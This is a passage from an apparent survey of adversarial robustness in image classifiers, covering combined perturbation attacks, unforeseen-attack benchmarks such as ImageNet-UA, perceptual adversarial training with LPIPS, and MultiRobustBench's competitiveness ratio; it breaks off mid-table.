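Recent methods mostly build on MSD, E-AT and RAMP. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) spread robustness across several sets of weights. They train an l1 specialist and an l∞ specialist, then use MSD to find a curve of intermediate weights that connects them. Networks near each end of the curve are the most robust to that specialist's type of noise, while those in between are the most robust to l2 noise. They build a mixture of experts from networks on this curve, with four versions of several layers and a small router that picks one version of each for every input.

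An attacker could try to make the router pick the wrong expert, so Zhang and Wang use only points on the curve whose worst single-attack accuracy is within two percentage points of the best. On CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, union accuracy was 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for MSD. These scores come from AutoAttack, but the router's hard switching could still hide useful gradients from three of AutoAttack's four attacks. Tests designed for this architecture would make the results more convincing.

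*S2O* (2026) extends RAMP with a penalty on correlations between a network's weights. It reports the best union accuracy of the methods it compares, at two sets of attack sizes.

Fine-tuning also works for attacks other than noise. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) started with a network with 51.4% accuracy under l∞ noise and 14.9% under the flow-field attack. Fine-tuning for 25 epochs on the worse of the two attacks gave a union accuracy of 42.0%, slightly above the 40.8% from training on both from scratch. Fine-tuning with Croce and Hein's sampling instead reached 39.4% in a little over half the time. The convex-hull argument covers only norm-bounded noise, so it gives no reason to expect this result.

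Some recent figures are hard to compare because "union" accuracy has more than one meaning. *Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with MSD, E-AT and RAMP but defines "union" as the average of l∞ and l2 accuracy. Under this definition, Croce and Hein's "max" network would score 55.9%, although its accuracy against an attacker who can choose either norm cannot exceed its l∞ accuracy of 45.7%.

Work on vision-language models, which match pictures to written descriptions, has concentrated on l∞ noise. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, and tests it under l∞ noise of 1/255 to 4/255. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which defends CLIP at the time of use instead of retraining it, also limits its attacker to bounded l∞ noise. Neither setting measures how such a model would do against l1 noise, which defeated most of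 the l∞-trained classifiers above.

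## Attacks that apply several changes to one image

Union accuracy is measured with an attacker who can use a different attack family for each image, but only one family per image. A real attacker could rotate an image by ten degrees and then add faint noise to it. A network may resist every allowed rotation and every allowed noise pattern separately but fail when the two are combined, in which case union accuracy overstates its robustness. The size of this error depends on which families the attacker combines and how much of each is allowed.

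### One budget shared by two families

Tramèr and Boneh define an affine attack, which combines changes from two families. For each image, the attacker picks a fraction β between 0 and 1, then applies a change from the first family at up to β times its usual limit and a change from the second at up to 1 − β times its usual limit. If the usual limits are 8/255 for l∞ noise, and 30 degrees and 3 pixels for the rotation-translation attack, an even split allows noise of up to 4/255 on an image rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 1.5 pixels. Setting β to 0 or 1 gives the two original attacks, so accuracy under the best affine attack cannot exceed union accuracy.

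Against a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of norm-bounded noise gains the attacker nothing. This is Tramèr and Boneh's Claim 3, and the proof is short. A linear classifier answers according to the sign of a weighted sum of the pixel values, so noise r changes its score by w · r, where w is the list of weights. Let A be the most that noise of the first kind can take off the true class's score at full size, and let B be the most that the second kind can. Halving the noise halves its effect, so a mix takes off at most

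β · A + (1 − β) · B

This is a weighted average of A and B, so it is never more than the larger one. If A is 3 and B is 2, an even mix takes off 2.5, and the attacker would do better to use the whole budget on the first attack. So if a mix can make the classifier mislabel an image, one of the two attacks alone can too.

This is essentially Croce and Hein's convex-hull argument, and it has the same weakness, since a deep network's decision boundary can be curved. Tramèr and Boneh give an example with the artificial data from Theorem 1. They use attack sizes of 1.5η for l∞ and 3 for l1, for which they had built a non-linear classifier with 65% union accuracy. The affine attacker uses a third of the l1 budget to set the strong feature to 0. Two-thirds of the l∞ budget is then enough to shift the mean of every weak feature to 0. The input now contains no information about its class, so no classifier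 can be right more than half the time.

### Why rotation and noise combine well

Theorem 4 shows that mixing l∞ noise with rotations and shifts does help the attacker, even against a linear classifier. It applies to the data from Theorem 2, where the attacker can move the strong feature to any of N positions, and to classifiers that give this feature the largest weight. The proof of Claim 3 fails here because a small movement can do as much damage as a large one.

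Suppose a picture's score is 1.1 and the full noise budget can take off 1. The most harmful movement also takes off 1, and it only moves the strong feature to the next position. Either attack alone leaves a score of 0.1 and the right answer. But moving to the next position uses only two of the N positions in the budget. With N = 49, the attacker keeps 47/49 of the noise budget, and the score falls to

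1.1 − 1 − 0.96 = −0.86

so the classifier gets the picture wrong. The theorem proves that such inputs exist, and therefore that the error rate under the affine attack is strictly higher than the union risk, but it doesn't say by how much.

Tramèr and Boneh measured the difference on the networks they had trained with the "max" strategy:

| Pictures | Families | Union accuracy (%) | Accuracy under affine attack (%) |
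|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l∞ noise, rotation and shift | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞ noise, rotation and shift | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞ noise, l1 noise | 61.1 | 58.0 |

They left out mixes of noise on MNIST because of the gradient masking there.

The results mostly fit the theory, with much larger drops for noise and rotation than for two kinds of noise. A network that was linear around each image would show no drop in the last row, so those three points must come from curvature in the decision boundary or from the extra searching. For the combinations with rotation, Tramèr and Boneh drew random rotations and shifts within the reduced range, ran an l∞ attack on each with the rest of the budget, and kept the worst result. Random draws find fewer harmful rotations than a grid search, so the first two affine accuracies are probably too high.

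### The full budget for each family

The affine attack makes the attacker give up noise in exchange for rotation. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* argues that there is little reason for this, because a person can hardly see l∞ noise of 8/255 on a rotated picture. It allows both budgets in full. The attacker may rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees, shift it by up to 3 pixels, and then add any l∞ noise within the usual limit.

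Rowe and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can then do better than guessing on data like that of Theorem 1, if the strong feature can move to an eighth of all positions. The best linear classifier gives equal weight to every position the strong feature might occupy, which dilutes that feature. With 392 features there are 49 such positions. If η is about 0.05, noise of size 2η leaves the strong feature contributing at most 0.9 to the sum, while the 48 weak features contribute −2.4 on average. The theorem states a minimum of 24 features because of a sign error near the end of the proof. The corrected minimum is about 47, which makes no difference for pictures. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, which may do better.

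For their experiments, Rowe and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and the attacked picture. To attack both ways at once, they found the worst of 300 turns and shifts and then ran a strong l∞ attack on the result. The accuracies (%) were:

| Training | l∞ noise | Rotation and shift | Union | Both on one picture |
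|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ noise | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| rotation and shift | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| the more harmful of the two | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| both on one picture | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| random choice of noise, movement or both | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

The network trained for the union lost almost 36 points when the attacker could use both families on one picture. The network in the last row had nearly the same union accuracy but lost only 14 points, and it trained in about 30 hours rather than 50. Oddly, training only on the combined attack gave a worse result against that attack than the random choice did. That network was also less robust to noise alone, so it may have learned less from such hard examples.

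These are again upper bounds, because the method uses the rotation that is most harmful before noise is added, and a less harmful rotation might leave the picture more vulnerable to noise.

Giving each change its full budget seems to matter, but it's hard to say how much. On MNIST, the accuracy of the network trained for the union fell from 91.3% to 44.5%, more than twice the drop Tramèr and Boneh found with the same limits and a shared budget. But when Rowe and colleagues used ordinary PGD for the noise, accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 70.0%, so the stronger noise attack accounts for much of the larger drop.

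### Colour changes, rotation and noise in sequence

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built a composite attack from six changes, each with its full budget. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material*, list the ranges for CIFAR-10:

| Change | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| hue | any position on the colour wheel |
| saturation | multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
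| brightness | −0.2 to +0.2 on every value |
| contrast | every value multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| rotation | up to 10 degrees either way |
| l∞ noise | 8/255 |

The order of the changes affects the result. For a pixel value of 0.5, adding 0.2 for brightness and then multiplying by 1.3 for contrast gives 0.91, while the reverse order gives 0.85. *Toward Adversarial Robustness via Semi-supervised Robust Training* (2020) tested noise after a spatial attack and a spatial attack after noise, and found both much stronger than a single attack. Six changes can be applied in 720 different orders, which is too many to try on every image.

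Hsiung and colleagues therefore let the attack learn the order. It keeps a six-by-six table of weights, with one row for each place in the sequence and one column for each change. For each place, it applies all six changes separately and blends the results using that row's weights. The blend varies smoothly with the weights, so the attack can compute which weights to raise to increase the loss. After each update, the attack rescales the table until every row and column adds up to 1, then converts it into an order that uses each change once.

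Within that order, the attack tunes the size of one change at a time with ten steps of projected gradient descent. It stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Otherwise, it tries a new order, up to five times.

Engstrom and colleagues had found that gradients worked poorly for searching over rotations and shifts, so Hsiung and colleagues' use of them needs some justification. Hsiung and colleagues compared their attack with a grid search over the five changes other than noise, applied in one fixed order. The gradient attack, with five random starts, fooled the networks more often and took much less time. Even ten settings for each of the five parameters would give a grid of 100,000 candidates per image.

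Learning the order of the changes made the attack much stronger. With all six changes, Hsiung and colleagues measured 10.8% accuracy for an l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network when the order was random and 3.7% when the attack learned it. Noise seems to do the most harm near the end. On ImageNet, a contrast change followed by noise fooled an l∞-trained network on 58.2% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 48.8% when the noise came first. This is probably because noise added last is fitted to the picture the network receives.

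Their defence, generalised adversarial training (GAT), uses the composite attack as the inner attack of adversarial training. It starts from an l∞-trained network because training from scratch was unstable. The CIFAR-10 accuracies (%) for one architecture were:

| Training | Unaltered | l∞ noise (AutoAttack) | Five changes, no noise | All six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.2 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
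| l∞ noise | 87.0 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| GAT, random order | 82.3 | 38.7 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
| GAT, learned order | 82.1 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |

GAT lowered l∞ accuracy by about seven points and raised accuracy under all six changes by 18 points. On ImageNet, it lowered l∞ accuracy from 28.9% to 20.9% and raised accuracy under all six changes from 2.8% to 11.8%. On both sets of images, the network trained on l∞ noise was less robust to the other five changes than the ordinary network.

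The single-attack results also show how much union accuracy can overstate robustness to combined changes. The l∞-trained network kept between 70.8% and 84.8% accuracy under each of the five changes other than noise. Its union accuracy over the five must have been at least 44.0%, the value if each change had fooled it on a different set of pictures. Its accuracy was only 21.3% when the attack combined the five changes, so at least half of the pictures that union accuracy would count as safe were vulnerable to the combination.

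### CARBEN and the objection to global changes

*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) provides a web demonstration of this attack and a leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under all six changes. A GAT network led on CIFAR-10 with 21.7%, and the runner-up scored 6.6%. The third, a large network, scored only 4.9%, although its accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.1%. Hsiung and colleagues also compared how the ten best l∞ networks on RobustBench ranked under AutoAttack and under composite attacks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.38 for all six changes and 0.16 for the five other than noise.

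They conclude that testing with noise alone is biased and incomplete. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because they come from only ten networks, and the top networks on a leaderboard tend to have similar scores. The leaderboard also favours GAT, which was trained on exactly the changes and ranges in the test, while the two networks ranked just below it were trained for noise.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of separate attacks, argues that CARBEN's rotations and colour shifts are global and therefore weaker than attacks that optimise over pixels, and that it is unclear how well CARBEN's results reflect robustness to multiple attacks. A brightness change has one number to adjust, while the flow-field attack has 2,048 on CIFAR-10. The criticism is fair for the changes applied separately, which do little damage, but less convincing for the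 combination, which leaves most networks with almost no accuracy. Adding pixelwise attacks to CARBEN's six changes could only lower the scores further, but it might change the ranking, since GAT doesn't train on them.

### Shared or full budgets

Any metric that covers composite attacks has to set a budget for the combination, and both rules for doing so have problems. Giving each change its full budget is easy to justify for rotation and faint noise, because the noise barely changes what a person sees. But visible changes add up. At CARBEN's limits, raising the contrast alone turns every value above about 0.77 fully white, and raising the brightness alone does the same above 0.8. Raising the brightness and then the contrast lowers that threshold to 0.57, which could erase much of a pale object. Colour can also matter for the label, as with ImageNet's separate classes for oranges and lemons.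 *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) limits how far an attacker can blur, distort or partly cover a picture, so that its meaning stays unchanged. Applying the same condition to combined changes may require smaller limits than each change would need alone.

Giving each attack its full budget also makes the score depend on how the list divides attacks into families. If the list contains l∞ noise of 8/255 twice, the attacker may add 16/255 in total. Two different norms cause a milder version of this problem, since their combined effect on a linear classifier can be as large as the sum of their separate effects, A + B. A shared budget avoids this, because splitting 8/255 between two copies of the same family still gives 8/255 in total.

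Sharing one budget between families of attack requires deciding how much of one counts as much as a given amount of another. The affine attack treats 15 degrees of rotation as equal to 4/255 of noise, but nothing about human vision or networks supports that choice. A compromise would be to share one budget among the kinds of noise and give rotation its own, provided that people can still label the combined images.

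The choice can also affect which network looks better. In Rowe and colleagues' results, the network trained on the more harmful attack scores 0.7 points higher in union accuracy than the network trained on a randomly chosen one, but 21 points lower when both attacks have their full budgets.

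## Scoring attacks the defender did not train on: mUAR and perceptual distance

GAT leads CARBEN's leaderboard partly because it trained on the same kinds of changes that the test uses. Defenders can train on any published list of attacks, but a real attacker may use one that isn't on it. Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore proposed testing networks on attacks whose form the defender did not know when designing the defence. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this unforeseen attack robustness, to distinguish it from robustness against several attacks known in advance.

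### How UAR compares a network with specialists

The score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), covers one attack family at six sizes, ε₁ to ε₆:

UAR = 100 × [Acc(ε₁) + … + Acc(ε₆)] / [ATA(ε₁) + … + ATA(ε₆)]

Acc(ε) is the network's accuracy under the attack at size ε. ATA(ε) is the best accuracy that adversarially trained networks reached at that size. According to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a score near 100 means that the network does about as well as a defence built with prior knowledge of the attack.

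The attack families have different units, so the sizes have to be matched by difficulty. The starting point is l∞ noise of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps on the 0–255 scale. For every other family, the researchers chose six sizes at which the best accuracies roughly match those for l∞. Kang, Sun and colleagues, in *advex-uar*, their code release, list these accuracies (%) for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

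| Attack | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ noise | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 362.8 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 356.2 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 449.6 |

Elastic is a version of the flow-field attack that limits how far each pixel may move and then smooths the movements. The JPEG attack changes the strengths of the cosine waves that a JPEG file combines to store each small block of a picture. Fog adds artificial fog in the most harmful pattern it can find.

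The match is fairly good for the first four sizes but poor for the last two, and even the largest Fog attack leaves 64.7% accuracy. UAR therefore divides by the sum of the best reference accuracies for each attack. A network whose six accuracies add up to 300 reaches 84% of the attainable total for JPEG but only 67% for Fog. Adding the accuracies before dividing also keeps the largest JPEG size from dominating. If the score were an average of six separate ratios, one extra point of accuracy at that size would raise the score by 15 points, because the best reference accuracy there is only 1.1%.

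An ordinary ResNet-50 has a UAR of 24.9 against Elastic. Its six accuracies therefore add up to about 100, or 17% per size on average:

100 × 100.2 / 402.3 = 24.9

The same network has a UAR of 1.8 against the JPEG attack. This is hardly better than giving every picture the same label, which would be right 1% of the time at each attack size and score 100 × 6 / 356.2 = 1.7.

The second version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* turned these scores into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Its summary score, mUAR, is the mean UAR over six attacks: l1 noise, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow (artificial snowflakes) and Gabor (a striped noise pattern). It leaves out l∞ and l2 noise, which most defenders train on. Defenders are asked not to train on these six attacks, because a network trained on all of them could have a high mUAR and still fail against a seventh, so its score would no longer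 measure robustness to unforeseen attacks. Nothing enforces this rule, and it doesn't stop a defender from training on something very similar.

MultiRobustBench later used a related normalised score, the competitiveness ratio. Both scores depend on how well the reference networks were trained. If a reference network is weak, other networks score higher and can exceed 100.

### Which kinds of robustness carry over

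The group had already measured how robustness transfers between attack families in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). They trained ResNet-50 networks against l∞, l2, l1, JPEG and Elastic attacks at a range of sizes, then tested every network against all 32 combinations of family and size. Training against Elastic at size 4 or more generally raised accuracy under equally strong Elastic attacks but lowered it under all the other families. They also found that a badly chosen range of sizes could make one family look stronger than another.

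UAR scores from the second version of the later paper show the same pattern. The l1 sizes here are for pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Training | UAR, l∞ | UAR, l1 | UAR, Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2.7 | 20.1 | 24.9 |
| l1, size 300 | 50 | 70 | – |
| l1, size 1,200 | 59 | 87 | – |
| Elastic, size 2 | 37 | – | 68 |
| Elastic, size 8 | 31 | – | 91 |

Training against larger l1 noise improved both scores. Training against elastic distortions gave some robustness to l∞ noise, but increasing the size of the distortions from 2 to 8 raised the Elastic score by 23 points and lowered the l∞ score by 6.

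These tests used attacks that aim at one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder for the attacker than causing any error at all. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, provide a grid of ordinary accuracies (%) on ImageNet-100, with AutoAttack for l∞ and l2 noise. They set the attack sizes so that people noticed the different kinds of change about equally often. ReColorAdv, the last attack, alters a picture's colours:

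| Training | Unaltered | l∞ | l2 | JPEG | Flow-field | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| l∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 |
| l2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 |
| JPEG | 84.8 | 13.7 | 1.8 | 74.8 | 0.3 | 21.0 |
| flow-field | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 |

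Robustness to l2 noise carried over to every other attack to some extent, whereas robustness to the flow-field attack and ReColorAdv hardly carried over. The l2 network also lost more accuracy on unaltered pictures than the l∞ network did, so stronger training may explain some of its advantage. But Kang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training at five pairs of sizes, and in each pair the l2 network did slightly worse under l∞ noise and better under everything else.

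In the second version's results, increasing the size of the l∞ training noise beyond 8/255 kept improving the UAR for l∞ noise but lowered mUAR. A test that used only l∞ noise would therefore have ranked networks with lower mUAR higher. The best l2 training reached an mUAR of 50.7, compared with 14.0 for an undefended network. Training on l∞ and l2 noise together took twice the computation and reached only 50.9.

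### The revised benchmark and its new score

In a 2023 revision under the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced both the attack list and the score. The name ImageNet-UA therefore refers to two different tests:

| Version | Attacks in the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| first, August 2019 | l1, a variant of JPEG, Elastic, Fog (suggested set) | UAR for each attack |
| second | l1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow, Gabor | mUAR |
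| 2023 revision | JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel | UA2 |

The revision describes 18 new attacks, counting the JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor attacks from 2019. Elastic, adapted from the flow-field attack, brings the total to 19. Eight form the test, and defenders may use the other eleven to tune their methods. Among the additions, Wood overlays a pattern of rings, Glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons and Pixel makes parts of the picture blocky.

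UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy) is simply the mean accuracy under the eight attacks, each at one medium size. It doesn't divide by a specialist's accuracy, so nobody has to train specialists for new attacks, but the difficulty of each attack now affects the score directly. ImageNet results (%) include:

| Network | Unaltered | l∞ noise, 4/255 | UA2 | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
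| DINOv2, large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 (Snow) |
| vision transformer, l∞-trained | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2, large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
| ResNet-50, l2-trained | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, l∞-trained | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 (several) |

ConvNeXt-V2, a modern network with no adversarial training, scores five points higher than the l2-trained ResNet-50. Yet the JPEG attack fools ConvNeXt-V2 on every picture, so its union accuracy over the eight attacks is zero. The older score, mUAR, can also rise while a network remains weak against one attack. Training a ResNet-50 with AugMix, which randomly mixes altered copies of each training picture, raised its mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2, but its UAR against JPEG stayed at 1.8.

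A single attack can also determine which network scores higher. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l2 training as a stronger baseline than l∞ training because the ResNet-50 trained on l2 noise scored 13.9 and the one trained on l∞ noise scored 10.0. But the l2 network's lead comes from the JPEG attack, under which it has 39.7% accuracy and the l∞ network has 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. The gap under JPEG may arise because rewriting a picture as cosine waves roughly preserves the l2 length of noise but can greatly change its l∞ length. Laidlaw and colleagues' grid supports l2 training more broadly, since l2 training also did much better than l∞ training there against the flow-field attack.

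DINOv2's first place is also doubtful because its results under ordinary PGD suggest gradient masking. Its accuracy was 16.7% at an l∞ size of 2/255 and still 14.4% at 8/255, a small drop for four times the noise. The first two attacks in AutoAttack reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% even at 2/255, while an l∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 46.8% to 43.6%. All eight attacks in UA2 rely on ordinary PGD, so stronger searches might lower DINOv2's 27.7% considerably.

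The attacks leave most pictures recognisable. In a multiple-choice study on 200 ImageNet classes, people correctly labelled 95.4% of unaltered pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones, though only 80.2% of those altered by the Glitch attack. Every network in the table scores far lower.

Some training methods improved UA2 without using the test attacks. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, PixMix, which mixes other images into the training pictures, raised an l∞-trained network's UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% and its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 84.3% to 87.1%. A method that learns what noise to add to resist several norms reached a UA2 of 51.1%. The revision's main text compares this with 21.4% for an l2-trained network, but its appendix lists an l∞-trained network at 39.8%, so the gain over the better baseline is about 11 points.

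### One perceptual distance in place of many families

Both scores still depend on which attacks are on the list. Laidlaw and colleagues try to avoid a list by allowing any change that people would not notice. Nobody can compute human perception exactly, so the researchers approximate it with a distance called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares how a neural network responds to two pictures.

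At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of numbers called activations. The program rescales each list to length 1, divides every layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, and joins everything into one long vector φ(x). The distance between two pictures is

d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂

Suppose the comparison uses five layers and a change to the picture rotates the activation list at every position by 13 degrees. The distance is then about 0.5, the limit Laidlaw and colleagues use in their CIFAR-10 tests. A shift or warp that changes many pixel values a lot may change these activations only slightly, so one limit can cover both warps and noise.

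To compare LPIPS with human judgement, researchers showed people pairs of pictures for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. They collected 14,000 answers for seven kinds of attack at three sizes each. The mean LPIPS distance for an attack correlated strongly with how often people noticed it (r = 0.94) when AlexNet, an older image classifier, supplied the activations. This correlation is between averages, so it doesn't guarantee that every picture within the limit looks unchanged. The study also tested only attacks meant to fool classifiers, and none meant to make LPIPS give a wrong distance.

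Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is adversarial training with this distance as the limit, so the inner attack may use any x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. Projecting back to this limit is difficult because a neural network defines it. The main attack, LPA (Lagrangian Perceptual Attack), therefore subtracts a penalty and maximises

loss(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε)

The penalty is zero within the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. For testing, LPA adjusts λ until it finds an example within the limit. Training uses a faster version whose examples may exceed the limit.

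PAT can take its activations from AlexNet or from the network in training. In the second case, the meaning of a given distance changes as the network learns. Accuracies (%) on CIFAR-10 were as follows, with l∞ noise of 8/255 and l2 noise of 1, twice the usual l2 limit. Union accuracy covers the four attacks other than LPA:

| Training | Unaltered | l∞ | l2 | Flow-field | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
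|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| l2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| "max" on all four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, own activations | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Both PAT networks matched or beat "max" in union accuracy without training on any of the four attacks, and they took about a quarter of the time to train. Under the flow-field attack, the AlexNet version even beat the specialist for that attack, which had 53.9% accuracy. But the AlexNet version was 12 points less accurate than "max" on unaltered pictures, and both versions were far less robust to l∞ noise than the l∞ specialist.

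On ImageNet-100, PAT had a union accuracy of 32.5% over five attacks, compared with 12.3% for the l2-trained network. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run "max" there because it required too much computation, so PAT's larger lead is over weaker baselines.

The paper also reports each network's mean accuracy on attacks it did not train on, but these figures understate the specialists' results. The published means for specialists match the sum of their accuracies on the unseen attacks divided by the total number of attacks, including the one they trained on. For the l2-trained network on ImageNet-100, dividing by four instead of five gives 39.2%, not the published 31.5%. PAT averages 48.6% on the same four attacks, so its lead is about nine points instead of the reported 15.

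PAT networks remain vulnerable within the threat model they trained for. Under LPA, the best of them was 9.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using LPA instead of testing many attacks, because the networks with the highest accuracy under LPA also had the highest union accuracy and the highest mean accuracy over unseen attacks. However, LPA leaves most networks with accuracy so close to zero that it can hardly rank them. On ImageNet-100, the l2-trained network scored 0.5% under LPA and the one trained against JPEG attacks scored 0.0%, although their union accuracies were 12.3% and 0.1%.

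### New attacks on PAT and LPIPS

The revised ImageNet-UA tested PAT on attacks that PAT's designers had not chosen. PAT reached a UA2 of 26.2% on ImageNet-100, and the best l2-trained network in the appendix reached 25.0% (the main text gives 22.6% for the best baseline). PAT's lead in average accuracy was therefore much smaller than on Laidlaw and colleagues' own attacks. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised the score to 29.5%, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 75.0% to 69.4%.

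LPIPS also inherits the weaknesses of the network that computes it. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for l∞ noise of up to 0.05 that would maximize the LPIPS distance. That limit is about three times the usual one for ImageNet, but they describe the noise as nearly imperceptible. On ImageNet-100, almost every picture ended up at an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from its original. A threat model with an LPIPS limit of 0.5 would therefore exclude these pictures, although a person would see little difference, and PAT is not designed to train on them.

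They also attacked LPIPS on the task its developers had used to evaluate it, deciding which of two distorted pictures looks more like an original. For one group of distortions, LPIPS agreed with people 83.5% of the time, but l∞ noise of 8/255 reduced this to 68.4%. Their alternative, R-LPIPS, is trained on human judgements with adversarial noise added to one of the pictures. Its agreement on the same group fell from 83.0% to 74.8% under the same kind of attack.

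When Ghazanfari and colleagues used R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS to limit the attacks on PAT networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell sharply:

| Network | LPA, LPIPS limit | LPA, R-LPIPS limit |
|---|---|---|
| PAT, own activations | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 9.8 | 0.2 |

They conclude that stronger attacks easily break PAT. The limit was 0.5 for both distances, but this may not allow the same amount of visible change under each. R-LPIPS gave much smaller distances than LPIPS for the l∞ noise described above, so its limit may let the attacker change the picture more. Their example pictures look almost unchanged, but matching the two limits properly would take a human study like the one for LPIPS.

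## MultiRobustBench: accuracy relative to a specialist for each attack

Limits on different kinds of change are hard to make equally strict, whether they are set in degrees, pixel values or perceptual distance. A score can partly avoid this problem by comparing each network's accuracy under an attack with that of a specialist trained on that attack, as mUAR does for six attack families. Dai and colleagues applied this idea to 180 attacks in MultiRobustBench, a leaderboard for CIFAR-10 networks. They also proposed a framework for stating which attacks the defender knew about.

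### Attack sets and knowledge sets

In this framework, an attack is one family at one size, so l2 noise of 0.50 and l2 noise of 0.51 are different attacks. The attack set K contains every attack that can occur in the test. The learner's knowledge set contains the attacks that the defender may use to train and select a network. There are three cases:

- Full knowledge: the two sets are the same. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained networks are an example, since they faced the same attack families in training and testing.
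- Partial knowledge: the defender knows about some of the attacks in the test but not all of them.
- No knowledge: the sets have nothing in common. For example, the defender prepares for faint noise, but the attacker covers part of the picture with a patch.

How much knowledge a defender has depends on the attacks in the test as well as those used in training. A defender who trains on l1, l2 and l∞ noise has full knowledge if the test covers only those three norms, but partial knowledge if it also includes warps. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic of the three cases for image classification, because attackers can use both old and new attacks.

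The defender's aim is to get close to the best network possible for the attack set. Formally, the defender wins if

error of the network on K / lowest error any network could have on K ≤ γ

where γ is a threshold fixed in advance. "Error on K" can mean the average error over the attacks, the highest error, or a list with one error for each attack. The benchmark's main score comes from the list, and compares accuracies instead of errors.

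### The competitiveness ratio

For a single attack P, the competitiveness ratio (CR) is

CR(P) = 100 × Acc(P) / Acc*(P)

Acc(P) is the network's accuracy under the attack. Acc*(P) is the best accuracy that any network could reach under it, which Dai and colleagues estimate with specialists. The average CR is the mean of CR(P) over all attacks in K, and the worst-case CR is the lowest value. An invented example with three attacks shows how the two can disagree:

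| Attack | Specialist's accuracy (%) | Network A: accuracy (%) | Network A: CR | Network B: accuracy (%) | Network B: CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 noise | 70 | 77 | 110 | 56 | 80 |
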